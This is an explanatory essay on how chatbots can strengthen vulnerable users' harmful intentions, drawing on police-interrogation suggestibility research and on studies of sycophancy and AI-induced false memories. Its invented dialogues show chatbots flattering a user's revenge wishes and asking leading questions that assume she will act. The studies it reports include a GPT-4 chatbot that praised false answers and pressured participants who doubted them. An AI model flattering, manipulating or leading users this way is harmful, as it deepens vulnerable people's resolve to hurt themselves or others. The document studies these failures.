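# How chatbots can amplify a vulnerable user's harmful intentions through suggestion

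## What does it mean for a chatbot to amplify a harmful intention?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are computer programs that converse in ordinary language, and many people use them to talk about private troubles. Some of these users are already thinking about harming themselves or another person. A conversation amplifies such thoughts, or a decision to act on them, if it makes them stronger, more certain or more detailed.

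In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she lost a job because a former friend lied, and that he ought to find out what that feels like. The chatbot replies that her anger makes complete sense after such a betrayal. She writes that she sometimes pictures him getting hurt, but that this is probably just tiredness. The chatbot doesn't mention the tiredness. It tells her that she has been patient for far too long and that wanting justice is a sign of self-respect, then asks what justice would look like. She answers that he would have to suffer as much as she did. The chatbot praises her honesty and asks how she will feel once it is done. She writes that she will feel calm, and that she is going to get revenge.

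The woman began with a grievance and a doubt and ended with a resolution, even though the chatbot's replies were all friendly and contained nothing that would help anyone hurt anybody. The chatbot's last question was leading because it assumed she would act, which she had not said. Psychologists who study police interviews use the term "interrogative suggestibility" for the tendency to accept what a questioner's messages imply and respond accordingly.

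### Thoughts, decisions, plans and acts

Ideation means thoughts of harming oneself or others, with or without a wish to act on them. An intention is a decision to act on such thoughts. A plan specifies how, when or where to act, and the act is the harm itself or an attempt at it. The woman's thoughts of her friend getting hurt are ideation, and she states an intention in her last message, but she has no plan.

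Not everyone goes through these stages in order. One person can imagine revenge in great detail with no wish to carry it out, and another can decide to act before thinking about how. So the amount of detail in a message is a poor guide to how firmly its writer has decided to act. Amplification can also happen without moving a person to the next stage. If the woman had only come to picture the scene more often and with less doubt, the conversation would have amplified her ideation without producing an intention.

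### Originating, amplifying, assisting and not objecting

A chatbot might originate an idea of harm by suggesting it to a user who had not thought of it, or amplify an idea the user already had. It might also assist by supplying practical help, or fail to object, continuing the conversation without encouraging or challenging the idea. The subject here is amplification, which is not sharply distinct from the other three.

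The woman's first message shows that amplifying an intention can be hard to distinguish from originating one. When she wrote that a man "ought to find out what it feels like," she could have meant that he should lose a job or that someone should hurt him. If the chatbot had been the first to mention injury, it would have added the idea of violence to resentment she already had. Whether that counts as amplifying or originating depends on how specific a user's thought must be before we say the intention was already there.

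Assistance overlaps with amplification because an intention can be amplified by becoming more detailed. A reply that fills a gap in a half-formed plan gives practical help, and it may also make the plan feel more real to the user. Even plain information can do this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, sometimes from a separate conversation. If the woman asked for her friend's usual working hours, an answer would be alarming, even though it would be trivial in most other conversations.

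Amplifying an intention is hardest to distinguish from not objecting to it. In ordinary talk, a listener who lets a remark pass has often accepted it, at least for the purposes of the conversation. Linguists call this accommodation, and Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, use the idea to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. A user may well take a chatbot's failure to object as agreement too. Researchers can test whether it has the same effect as praise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a suitable design, though for a different outcome. Some participants talked to an AI instructed to support their views, others to one instructed to stay impartial, and in two of the studies another group talked to one that questioned their views. All the AIs had the same instructions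 for tone, formatting and conversational style. If an impartial chatbot strengthened an intention as much as an approving one, failing to object would be the larger part of the problem.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Technological folie à deux*, an account of chatbots and mental illness by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), explains that the conversation so far shapes each new reply. The technical primer in Dohnány and colleagues' preprint specifies that the model receives the entire conversation history on every turn, together with any standing instructions from the company or the user. Some products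 also include stored information about the user from earlier conversations.

The woman's account is the only information the chatbot has about her former friend, so a reply that fits the text will usually accept it. The text also includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, and after two warm and approving ones, a third is a more natural continuation than a sudden objection. Developers also train the model on people's ratings of its replies, which tends to favour agreement because raters like to have their views confirmed.

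A user's wording can measurably affect a chatbot's reply. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, kept the user's situation the same and changed only the social cues in the message. Language that sought approval or applied emotional pressure often made the replies more sycophantic, while counter-framing tended to make them less so. The woman might have received a different reply about the same situation if she had asked for reasons to let the matter go.

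Dohnány and colleagues studied how paranoia changed over whole conversations. They had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot, for ten turns. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether coworkers had deliberately left them out of a lunch. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next one (a regression coefficient of 0.45), and paranoia in the chatbot's messages also predicted paranoia in the user's (0.37). The researchers call this bidirectional belief amplification. Because no person took part, the result is evidence about how the model adapts to a paranoid user, but only weak evidence about people. The researchers also assigned the chatbot personas, some of them paranoia-reinforcing, so the figures do not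 describe its default behaviour.

### Sycophancy and validation

Sycophancy is a chatbot's bias towards agreeing with, praising or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Researchers disagree on what the word covers. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found it applied to agreement with false claims, excessive praise and withholding corrective feedback. All three could occur in a conversation about revenge, but a test for one may not detect the others. For example, a chatbot that never agrees with a false claim might still praise a user's terrible decision.

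That second failing matters more here, since no one can look up whether "he deserves to suffer" is true. *Social Sycophancy* (2025) attempted to measure sycophancy on questions with no correct answer. It defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the positive self-image a person tries to maintain in company. It counts five forms of this protection: emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, indirect suggestions for action, and acceptance of the user's framing. On open-ended questions, eight models protected face 47% more than human respondents did. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models in 42% of cases affirmed conduct that human judges had found inappropriate.

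The list includes both emotional validation and moral endorsement, which need to be distinguished when a user has harmful intentions. A reply validates a feeling, belief or plan when it treats it as justified. Telling the woman that anger is a natural response to losing a job validates a feeling. Agreeing that her friend lied on purpose validates a belief, and agreeing that he should suffer for it comes close to validating a plan. A reply can validate the feeling without validating the belief or the plan. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sample answer to a user who thinks that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The answer acknowledges that the user is frightened and under stress, then states that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts.

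Researchers can also apply the distinction to real conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They coded replies that acknowledged a suicidal user's feelings separately from replies that encouraged self-harm, and found that the chatbots frequently acknowledged these feelings but rarely encouraged self-harm.

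Validating a person's feelings often also validates their account of what happened. "Your anger makes complete sense after such a betrayal" sounds like sympathy, but it also accepts, on the user's word alone, that there was a betrayal. A more careful reply would say that losing the job must have hurt and leave open what the friend did.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots, found that one component of sycophancy, excitement, was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot, but obsequiousness was not. The paper raises the possibility that the qualities that make an AI seem understanding also make it sycophantic, in which case developers could not fix sycophancy by adding empathy.

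This is a particular concern with companion chatbots, which companies design to serve as a friend or partner. Dohnány and colleagues describe Replika and Character.AI as built to substitute for human company. They use the term "companionship-reinforcing behaviours" for whatever strengthens a user's bond with a chatbot, including sycophancy, human-like features, replies that deepen the user's isolation and tactics that prolong the conversation. General-purpose chatbots show such behaviours too, so the two kinds of product differ in degree. *DelusionEval* (2026) found that contemporary chatbots still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals, conversations in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising.

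### Who is vulnerable, and how many people are exposed

"Vulnerable" may refer to a lasting trait, an illness or a passing state. A trait such as an insecure attachment style could make a chatbot's constant availability and lack of rejection especially attractive. Among illnesses, psychosis makes people prone to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and Dohnány and colleagues suggest that this puts them at greater risk from a chatbot that confirms what they suspect. Passing states include isolation, sleeplessness and the week after being fired. The woman in the example might have no diagnosis or unusual trait and still be vulnerable at midnight in a way she would not be at noon, so a safeguard that looked only for diagnoses would miss her.

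Emotional use of chatbots is common, though estimates vary with the question and the people surveyed. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Only 3% used Character.ai, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, so much of the emotional use probably takes place on general-purpose products. Among adults under 30, 20% used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study that found higher rates, partly because it counted only people who already used generative AI. Nearly a third of them had used it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in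 severe psychological distress, which suggests that people in greater distress are more likely to have these conversations.

Far fewer users voice an intention to harm themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At the 700 million weekly users whom Dohnány and colleagues cite, that is about a million people a week. The estimate is rough, since OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, and it combines planning with intent. It is also based on what users wrote, so it doesn't measure how many became more determined during the conversation. OpenAI gave no corresponding figure for users who thought of harming others.

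### The causal question

A chatbot amplifies a harmful intention when its replies cause that intention to grow. An intention can also grow during a conversation for other reasons, so judging a case means asking whether the person would have gone as far without the chatbot's replies.

We can't tell from a chat log alone whether the chatbot amplified the woman's intention. She may have been moving toward a decision before she opened the chatbot, and may have opened it for that reason. The same last message could express a new decision, an old one she now felt able to admit, or agreement that she didn't privately feel. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that causes are difficult to infer from the anecdotal reports of suicide, violence and delusion that prompted their work. They also note that some users report fewer suicidal thoughts after using a chatbot, so some people might have been worse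 off without its replies.

Whether a chatbot amplified an intention also depends on what its replies are compared with. Without a chatbot, the woman might have phoned a sister who calmed her down, or found a forum that urged her on more crudely. Those alternatives matter for whether chatbots raise or lower the amount of harm overall. To judge how a chatbot should respond, it is more useful to imagine the same woman on the same evening getting a different reply, perhaps one that responded to her remark about being tired. Amplification can also be partial. A chatbot may lead someone to reach in a night a decision they would otherwise have reached in a month, which leaves less time for anyone to notice.

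## What did research on police questioning find about suggestibility?

Psychologists who study police interviews have long asked a similar causal question, whether a person would have said the same thing to a different questioner. Courts need an answer because innocent people sometimes confess. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) report in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* that false confessions by the convicted person or a co-defendant contributed to nearly 30% of the American wrongful convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. In a broader American register of more than 3,600 exonerations, 13% of the people had themselves confessed. No one knows how often people falsely confess, because neither figure includes suspects whom police released before trial or prisoners whose innocence was never discovered.

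Police can obtain a false confession without violence. In the Reid technique, the most influential method of interrogation in the United States, an investigator who has decided that a suspect is lying accuses them outright, rejects their denials and may cite evidence that doesn't exist. The investigator may also pretend to sympathise, suggesting that the act was an accident or that someone provoked it. The interrogation leads up to a question to which either answer is a confession, such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?"

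That is a leading question, one whose wording implies the answer or assumes something unproven. Much milder ones can affect what people later report. *Measuring Interrogative Suggestibility* (Bain, 2002) describes a 1974 experiment in which Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a short film of a traffic accident. They asked half the viewers how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and used "smashed into" for the other half. A week later, those who had heard "smashed into" were more likely to report having seen broken glass. In 1978, Loftus and two other colleagues found that misleading suggestions had more effect the longer they came after the event. In another experiment, people who described a filmed murder in their own words were more accurate than people who answered questions about it, and open questions produced more accurate answers than leading ones.

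Loftus and Palmer's viewers faced no consequences for wrong answers, and nobody challenged their correct ones. To explain false confessions, researchers also have to account for what happens when a questioner refuses to accept an answer.

### How a suggestion takes hold

In 1986 the psychologists Gisli Gudjonsson and Noel Clark published a model of interrogative suggestibility that covers both leading questions and pressure. They apply the term only to formal questioning in a closed social interaction. McGroarty (2007), in *The Effects of Interrogative Pressure in Simulated Forensic Interviews*, explains that accepting a questioner's message means finding it credible, whether or not it becomes part of the person's memory.

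In the model, the officer and the interviewee both arrive with expectations. The officer has a theory of what happened and tends to ask questions that fit it, so a mistaken theory can produce misleading questions. The interviewee's mood, attitude to the police and past experience of questioning affect how they try to cope with the interview.

Interviewees may accept a suggestion if they are uncertain of the answer, perhaps because the event was long ago or they remember it poorly. They also have to trust the questioner, because someone who suspects a trick is less likely to go along with what a question implies. Gudjonsson and Clark added a third condition, which is that interviewees think they ought to know the answer or have to give one. This expectation makes it harder for an uncertain, trusting person to say "I don't know."

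Even when all three conditions hold, a person may still resist the suggestion. Suppose an officer asks a witness whether the robber's car was blue, but the witness saw no car. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026), in *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls*, distinguish three ways of resisting. The witness can say "no", say "I don't know", or explain that there wasn't a car. The explanation shows that the witness noticed the question had introduced the car. "I don't know" is more ambiguous, since the witness may be unable to tell whether the car came from the robbery or from the officer. Psychologists call the ability to keep track of where a memory came from "source monitoring". According to Polczyk, Kuczek and colleagues (2024), in *Interrogative Suggestibility Revisited*, Gudjonsson has recently made failure of source monitoring the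 main mechanism of his theory.

The questioner's reaction then affects the answers that follow. Gudjonsson and Clark focused mainly on negative feedback, meaning any signal that an earlier answer was unsatisfactory. An officer can give this signal by saying that the suspect is lying, staying silent, or repeating the question. In 1988 Register and Kihlstrom repeated a set of questions without any criticism, and participants still changed some of their answers. They may have taken the repetition as a hint that they had been wrong, although some may have forgotten their first answers.

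A British criminal case suggests that a low score on a suggestibility test may mean only that the person distrusted the tester. Gudjonsson (2021), in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, recounts how a defence expert tested Engin Raghip before his trial in 1987 and found him no more suggestible than average. Gudjonsson tested him twice in 1988 and found him abnormally suggestible both times. The Court of Appeal dismissed Raghip's application because the results conflicted. Gudjonsson then learned that Raghip had been very suspicious of the first expert, who had annoyed him, and began to study how suspicion and anger affect suggestibility. His findings helped to reopen the case, and Raghip won his appeal in 1991. The case involves one man and two testers, one of whom had devised the test, so it can't establish much about people in general.

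### Measuring Yield and Shift

Gudjonsson designed the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale to look like a memory test. It has two versions, which use different stories but the same procedure. The tester reads out a short story containing 40 details and asks the person to recall as much as they can. About 50 minutes later the person usually recalls it again, and then answers 20 questions.

Five of the questions are neutral and 15 are leading. Some of the leading questions contain a false premise, some invite a "yes" to something that wasn't in the story, and others offer two false alternatives, as in "Were the assailants armed with knives or guns?" After the last question, whatever the answers were, the tester tells the person that they have made a number of errors and must answer the questions again more accurately.

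A person's Yield score, or Yield 1, is the number of leading questions they give in to during the first round. Yield 2 is the same count after the criticism. Shift is the number of answers that distinctly change between the rounds, so going from "yes" to "no" adds a point but going from "not sure" to "no" does not.

A hypothetical 14-year-old boy gives in to 8 of the 15 leading questions in the first round. After the criticism, he gives in to 4 more but resists 1 that he gave in to before. He also switches from one false alternative to the other on another leading question and changes his answer to a neutral question. His Yield 2 is 8 + 4 − 1 = 11, and his Shift is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7.

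The table compares his scores with the averages for 183 Italian schoolchildren aged 13 to 15, reported in Gudjonsson and Giostra's *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (2024). The figures in brackets in the last column are standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary.

| Score | What it counts | Maximum | The boy | Average, ages 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
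| Yield 1 | Leading questions accepted before criticism | 15 | 8 | 6.93 (3.60) |
| Yield 2 | Leading questions accepted after criticism | 15 | 11 | 7.99 (3.77) |
| Shift | Distinct changes of answer | 20 | 7 | 5.63 (3.20) |
| Total suggestibility | Yield 1 plus Shift | 35 | 15 | 12.58 (5.32) |

Shift has a higher maximum than Yield because it also includes changed answers to the neutral questions. It counts changes in either direction, so the boy got one point of Shift for rejecting a false suggestion he had accepted earlier, even though that change doesn't suggest weakness.

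All his scores are within one standard deviation of the average, so he is not unusually suggestible for his age. In the full sample of 454 children aged 10 to 15, the average child gave in to about half of the leading questions before receiving any criticism.

The scores are fairly reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common check, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items in a test measure the same thing more consistently. For these children, it was 0.82 for both Yield scores and 0.70 for Shift. In *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021) gave an online version to 560 students and found that Yield and Shift were separate factors, which supports scoring them separately.

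The test is reliable but not very realistic. Many of its questions are more blatantly misleading than a court would usually allow, and Polczyk and colleagues found lower Yield and Shift scores when they used a milder set. The test also concerns a story about strangers. It can show that someone will accept a false detail about a robbery, but this doesn't show that they would accept a questioner's view of what they themselves want or ought to do.

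### Going along without believing

A person who agrees with a false detail may believe it or may just want the interview to go smoothly. Compliance means going along with someone's wishes or statements without privately accepting them. People comply mostly because they are eager to please or want to avoid confrontation.

Gudjonsson measured compliance with a separate questionnaire, the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, a list of 20 statements that people mark as true or false of themselves. In his original adult sample its alpha was 0.71, and when people took it twice, one to three months apart, their scores correlated at 0.88. (A correlation of 0 means two scores are unconnected, and 1 means they rise together perfectly.) One weakness is that the questionnaire relies on how people describe themselves, whereas the suggestibility test records what they do.

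The difference between believing and going along also separates two types of false confession. Kassin and Wrightsman proposed in 1985 that some false confessions are voluntary, made without prompting from police, and that interrogation produces two other types. In a compliant confession, the suspect knows they are innocent but confesses to escape the situation or gain something. In an internalised confession, the suspect comes to believe they may have committed the crime.

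Kassin and colleagues cite the 1989 Central Park jogger case as an example of compliance. Five teenagers confessed after lengthy interrogations and immediately retracted their confessions. Courts convicted them anyway, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

Peter Reilly's confession was internalised. In 1973, 18-year-old Reilly found his mother beaten to death. Police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed a lie-detector test, which they said was infallible. At first he said only that the test was giving him doubts. Hours later he said that it "really looks like I did it", and then he described a vivid but false memory of the killing. A court convicted him, but his innocence was later established. Gudjonsson and his colleague MacKeith introduced the term "memory distrust syndrome" for this condition, in which people lose confidence in their own memory and come to rely on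 what others tell them.

Reilly's doubt became a belief over the course of one interrogation. Some such beliefs fade soon afterwards, but others have lasted for years. In Iceland in the 1970s, six suspects confessed to two assumed murders, and five of them believed their own confessions for between a month and several years. The police had kept the six in solitary confinement for between 88 and 741 days. These cases show that questioning can give people a false and lasting belief about their own actions, but they provide little evidence of how often that happens under gentler conditions.

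One way to measure whether suggestions last in ordinary conditions is to ask people to recall the story again a week after the test. When Gudjonsson and Giostra did this with children, the children included an average of 0.71 false details from the leading questions, after accepting an average of 7.54 in the first round. Most of the suggestions apparently did not last. The drop may exaggerate how many false details the children rejected, though, because by then they recalled only about 11 of the story's 40 real details. Some may have believed a false detail but not thought to mention it.

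### Is Shift partly compliance?

Someone who changes an answer just after hearing that they made errors may have reconsidered, or may be trying to satisfy the tester. If many people change their answers to satisfy the tester, Shift partly measures compliance.

In Gudjonsson's original sample of 119 adults, compliance correlated more strongly with Shift (0.53) than with Yield 1 (0.40), as expected on that view. Among the Italian children, it correlated more strongly with Yield 1 (0.50) than with Shift (0.17). Compliance may therefore affect both scores, by amounts that vary with age or between samples.

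A more direct test is to ask people where they think a detail came from. Mastroberardino and Marucci did this in 2013, after giving participants the standard test. They counted an answer as compliant if the person had accepted a false detail but knew that it had appeared only in the question. Such answers made up at most about 12% of responses for Yield and 13% for Shift in any experimental condition. In a later study by Polczyk and colleagues, participants who knew that a detail was missing from the story still went along with the suggestion in up to 34% of cases. Polczyk and colleagues then ran three more experiments and again found that many people gave in or changed their answers despite having noticed the discrepancy.

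Some of those people may have believed the suggestion rather than gone along with it to be polite. Participants don't know that the questions contain deliberate falsehoods, so someone who can't remember a detail from the story may reasonably assume that the tester knows better. That person has accepted the suggestion, even though their memory of the story is correct. The experiments therefore show that people can give in without confusing their sources, but not how many of them privately disagreed.

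Suggestibility scores alone can't show whether someone believes what they have said. In 2006, Woolston, Bain and Baxter asked some participants to go along with whatever the interviewer seemed to want, and these participants scored higher on every measure. According to McGroarty, the researchers concluded that deliberate compliance can look much like genuine vulnerability. To tell them apart, a tester needs further evidence, such as what the person says later to someone who has no stake in the answer.

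### Which people give in more readily

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Otgaar and colleagues combined studies of how suggestibility and compliance relate to false confession. They measured effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In field studies, the effect was 1.09 for suggestibility and 1.28 for compliance. In laboratory experiments, it was 0.33 for suggestibility and not significant for compliance. Field researchers often can't confirm that a confession was false, and laboratory researchers can't put participants under anything like the pressure of a murder inquiry. Suggestible people are probably at greater risk of confessing falsely, but how much greater is uncertain.

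Memory and intellectual ability have some of the clearer links to suggestibility. People who recall less of the story tend to score higher for suggestibility, which fits the model because they have more to be uncertain about. People with lower IQ scores also tend to be more suggestible, and the link is stronger among those below 100 than among those above it. Of the neurodevelopmental conditions, intellectual disability is most strongly linked to suggestibility.

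Findings on other diagnoses are mixed. According to Gudjonsson and colleagues, people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder are not significantly more vulnerable to leading questions or pressure, though they give unusually many "don't know" answers. One study found no significant difference in suggestibility between people with high-functioning autism and others of similar intellect. In their own study of 95 children with dyslexia and 109 without, Gudjonsson and colleagues found that poor verbal recall and difficulty spotting absurdities in stories accounted for much of the relationship between dyslexia and suggestibility. A child who doesn't notice that a story makes no sense may also fail to notice when a question adds a detail to it.

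In the Italian sample, children aged 10 to 12 were more compliant than those aged 13 to 15 (d = 0.54) and gave in to more leading questions (d = 0.34), but the two groups hardly differed in Shift (d = 0.07). In an American experiment in which researchers accused participants of crashing a computer, participants aged 12–13 and 15–16 were more likely to sign a false confession than those aged 18–26. Kassin and colleagues explain that by 15 or 16, adolescents can reason about as well as adults in calm conditions, but do worse when emotions are strong.

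Suggestibility seems to be linked more to how anxious people are during the test than to how anxious they generally are. In a 1988 study, Gudjonsson found that people who were anxious during the test scored higher, and that the correlation with Shift was particularly high after the criticism. A general tendency to be anxious has usually correlated only weakly with suggestibility. These correlations don't establish that anxiety makes people change their answers, because finding criticism hard to bear might cause both the anxiety and the changed answers.

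The evidence linking self-esteem to suggestibility is weak. *A systematic review on the relationship between self-esteem and interrogative suggestibility* found nine relevant studies, four of which reported no significant correlation. The studies averaged 62 eligible participants, so some could easily have missed a modest effect. Where there was a correlation, it was most notable for Yield 1. This fits poorly with the usual view that Yield depends mainly on memory and thinking, and Shift on anxiety and self-esteem. Polczyk and colleagues tried to raise participants' self-esteem before the test, but this did not reduce their suggestibility. Across their three experiments, suggestibility correlated inconsistently with self-esteem, anxiety and the main personality traits.

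People with a history of abuse or other adversity also tend to be more suggestible and compliant, and to report more false confessions, though this evidence is correlational too. Accounts of false confession describe tiredness mainly as a form of pressure. Gudjonsson listed being allowed to sleep among the reasons suspects have made compliant confessions. This suggests that some exhausted people confess so they can sleep, but it doesn't establish that losing sleep makes people more likely to believe a suggestion.

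### The questioner's manner and warnings

A person's score also depends on how the interviewer behaves. Bain and Baxter (2000), in *Interrogative Suggestibility*, tested 56 people with an interviewer who was either friendly or abrupt. People with the abrupt interviewer had higher Shift and total scores, but the interviewer's manner made little difference to how people first answered the leading questions. Baxter and Boon (2000) had interviewers deliver the criticism in a friendly, firm or stern way, and Shift and Yield 2 rose as the manner became harsher.

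The researchers suggest that a severe interviewer makes people feel uncertain and inferior. People then focus on their discomfort instead of trying to remember the story, and may change a correct answer to relieve that discomfort.

Bain expected an abrupt manner to affect adolescents even more than adults, but their suggestibility scores were lower with the abrupt interviewer, significantly so for leading questions after the criticism. Perhaps they trusted a rude adult less, as Raghip had distrusted his first tester. Researchers can't assume that a manner that makes adults more suggestible will do the same to teenagers.

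Warnings can make people less suggestible. In 1982 Greene, Flynn and Loftus showed participants slides of a crime and then gave them a misleading written account of it. Participants warned beforehand resisted the false details better, apparently because they examined the account more closely. Boon and Baxter later warned people that the suggestibility test might contain misleading questions, which lowered both Yield and Shift but did not eliminate them.

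Polczyk and colleagues also found that warnings lowered both scores, especially when participants knew that the suggested detail had not been in the story. A warning that some questions are misleading gives people who have already noticed a problem a reason to trust their own memory, but it is of little use to someone who can't tell which questions are misleading.

Bain, Baxter and Fellowes (2004), in *Interacting Influences on Interrogative Suggestibility*, varied both the interviewer's manner and the warning. The warning lowered Yield. It also lowered Shift when the interviewer was abrupt, but raised it when the interviewer was friendly. Shift counts corrections as well as mistakes, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the warning failed. People who felt at ease and knew that some questions were misleading may have used the second round to take back suggestions they had accepted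 in the first.

In these experiments, friendliness generally made adults less suggestible, perhaps because it is easier to contradict someone who seems unlikely to mind. One might have expected the opposite from the Gudjonsson-Clark model, because friendliness encourages trust. Bain and Baxter's friendly interviewer still told people that they had made errors, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a friendly questioner who tells them that they are right.

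## Does the theory carry over to a chatbot that agrees instead of pressing?

Chatbots often tell people they are right, whereas the Gudjonsson-Clark model was built for questioners who may refuse to accept an answer. The table compares a police interview with a user's private conversation with a chatbot.

| Part of the theory | Police interview | Conversation with a chatbot | Does it carry over? |
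|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Formal, private, hard to leave | Informal, private, easy to leave | Partly |
| Uncertainty | About what happened | About what the user feels or what someone else meant | Yes |
| Trust | The interviewee thinks the officer is sincere | The user thinks the chatbot is well informed or on their side | Yes |
| Expectation | The interviewee ought to know the answer | The user ought to know their own mind, and the chatbot ought to know the rest | Partly |
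| Source of the premise | Usually the officer | Usually the user | No |
| Feedback | Criticism, repeated questions | Agreement, praise | No |
| Manner | Often stern | Friendly | No |
| Subject of the answers | A past event | Often a wish or a decision | No |

People are often unsure how angry they are, or whether they would ever act on their anger, and may rely on a chatbot's view. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people with less confidence in their own judgement deferred more readily to an AI than to a human adviser. Trust also comes more easily with a chatbot than in a police station. Engin Raghip's suspicion of his first tester seems to have protected him from suggestion, but someone who has chosen to confide in a chatbot has less reason to be suspicious.

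Expectation is more complicated. Users may expect the chatbot to know the answer, which is a form of trust. But if the chatbot asks what they truly want, they are in the interviewee's position, because most people feel they should be able to answer that.

A bigger obstacle to applying the theory is where the premise comes from. On the suggestibility scales, the tester supplies every false detail. A chatbot mostly returns the user's own idea, so there may be nothing false for the user to accept. The theory can apply only to what the chatbot changes, such as using a stronger verb or dropping a "maybe".

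Shift has almost no counterpart either, since an agreeing chatbot doesn't tell users that they have made errors. It could still put mild pressure on them by returning to a question they had avoided. People probably find a friendly interviewer easier to contradict, but a chatbot that agrees with users gives them little to contradict.

The scales also measure answers that are right or wrong whatever the person says, such as a witness's answer about whether the robbers had guns. But a man who accepts that he wants revenge may come to want it more because he accepted it.

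### One conversation, turn by turn

In another invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his brother humiliated him at a family dinner. He writes that part of him might want to hurt his brother, but that he doesn't really know. The chatbot replies, "You want to hurt him because he hurt you first."

This paraphrase drops "part of me", "might" and "I don't know", and adds a reason. Strictly, the theory predicts neither yielding nor compliance here, because the chatbot hasn't asked the man anything or pressured him. If he doesn't object to the sentence, he may agree with it, he may not have noticed the change, or he may not have thought it worth correcting.

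He goes on describing the dinner. The chatbot then asks, "When you hurt him, what do you want him to understand?" This leading question assumes that he will act. The theory predicts that he will yield if he is unsure of his intentions, trusts the chatbot and feels that he should have an answer. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Elizabeth Loftus said that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory. The man's attention is likewise on what his brother should understand rather than on whether he will hurt him. He replies that he wants his brother to know how small he felt, without saying that he will hurt anyone or denying it.

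Finally, the chatbot offers to help him decide what to do when he sees his brother on Saturday. An offer can't be true or false, so he can't yield to it as he might to a leading question. The theory predicts compliance at most. He might say "okay" to be agreeable, though many people would feel less need to be polite to a program than to a police officer. He might also say it because he wants the help.

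The theory therefore makes its clearest prediction about the question, although the conversation began to change with the paraphrase. The man could have resisted the question by answering, "I never said I was going to."

### Experiments with misleading chatbots

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's leading questions can distort memory. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. The control group went straight to a memory test. The other groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One group answered in an online survey, one in a conversation with a scripted chatbot, and one in a conversation with a generative chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on the answers.

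One misleading question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The table shows how many of the five false details participants later reported as true.

| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

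These percentages are shares of details, not of people. The average person in the generative group accepted 1.82 of the five details. Almost everyone came back a week later, and the generative group's rate had hardly changed. The control group's rate had nearly doubled, which narrowed the gap from about 26 percentage points to 16. The first memory test also included the false details, so it may have planted some of them in the control group's memories.

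The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so it apparently mattered little whether a chatbot or a form asked the questions. The generative chatbot's comments seem to have made the difference. When someone accepted a false detail, the chatbot told them they were correct, repeated the detail, explained its importance and praised their attention. This closely resembles how a sycophantic chatbot behaves.

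However, the chatbot also criticised people who resisted. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo, and the participant later reported having seen it. The generative condition combined praise with the kind of negative feedback that Gudjonsson and Clark studied. The researchers also introduced the system as a police chatbot, which may have given it authority. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can mislead people through questions and comments, but it can't show how much praise contributes by itself.

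People were more susceptible if they had used chatbots less, were more familiar with AI technology in general, or were more interested in crime investigations. Age, gender, education and how trustworthy people found the AI made no significant difference. The finding on trust fits poorly with a theory in which people yield only if they trust the source. These results are tentative, because Chan and colleagues tested 17 characteristics and might have found one significant link by chance.

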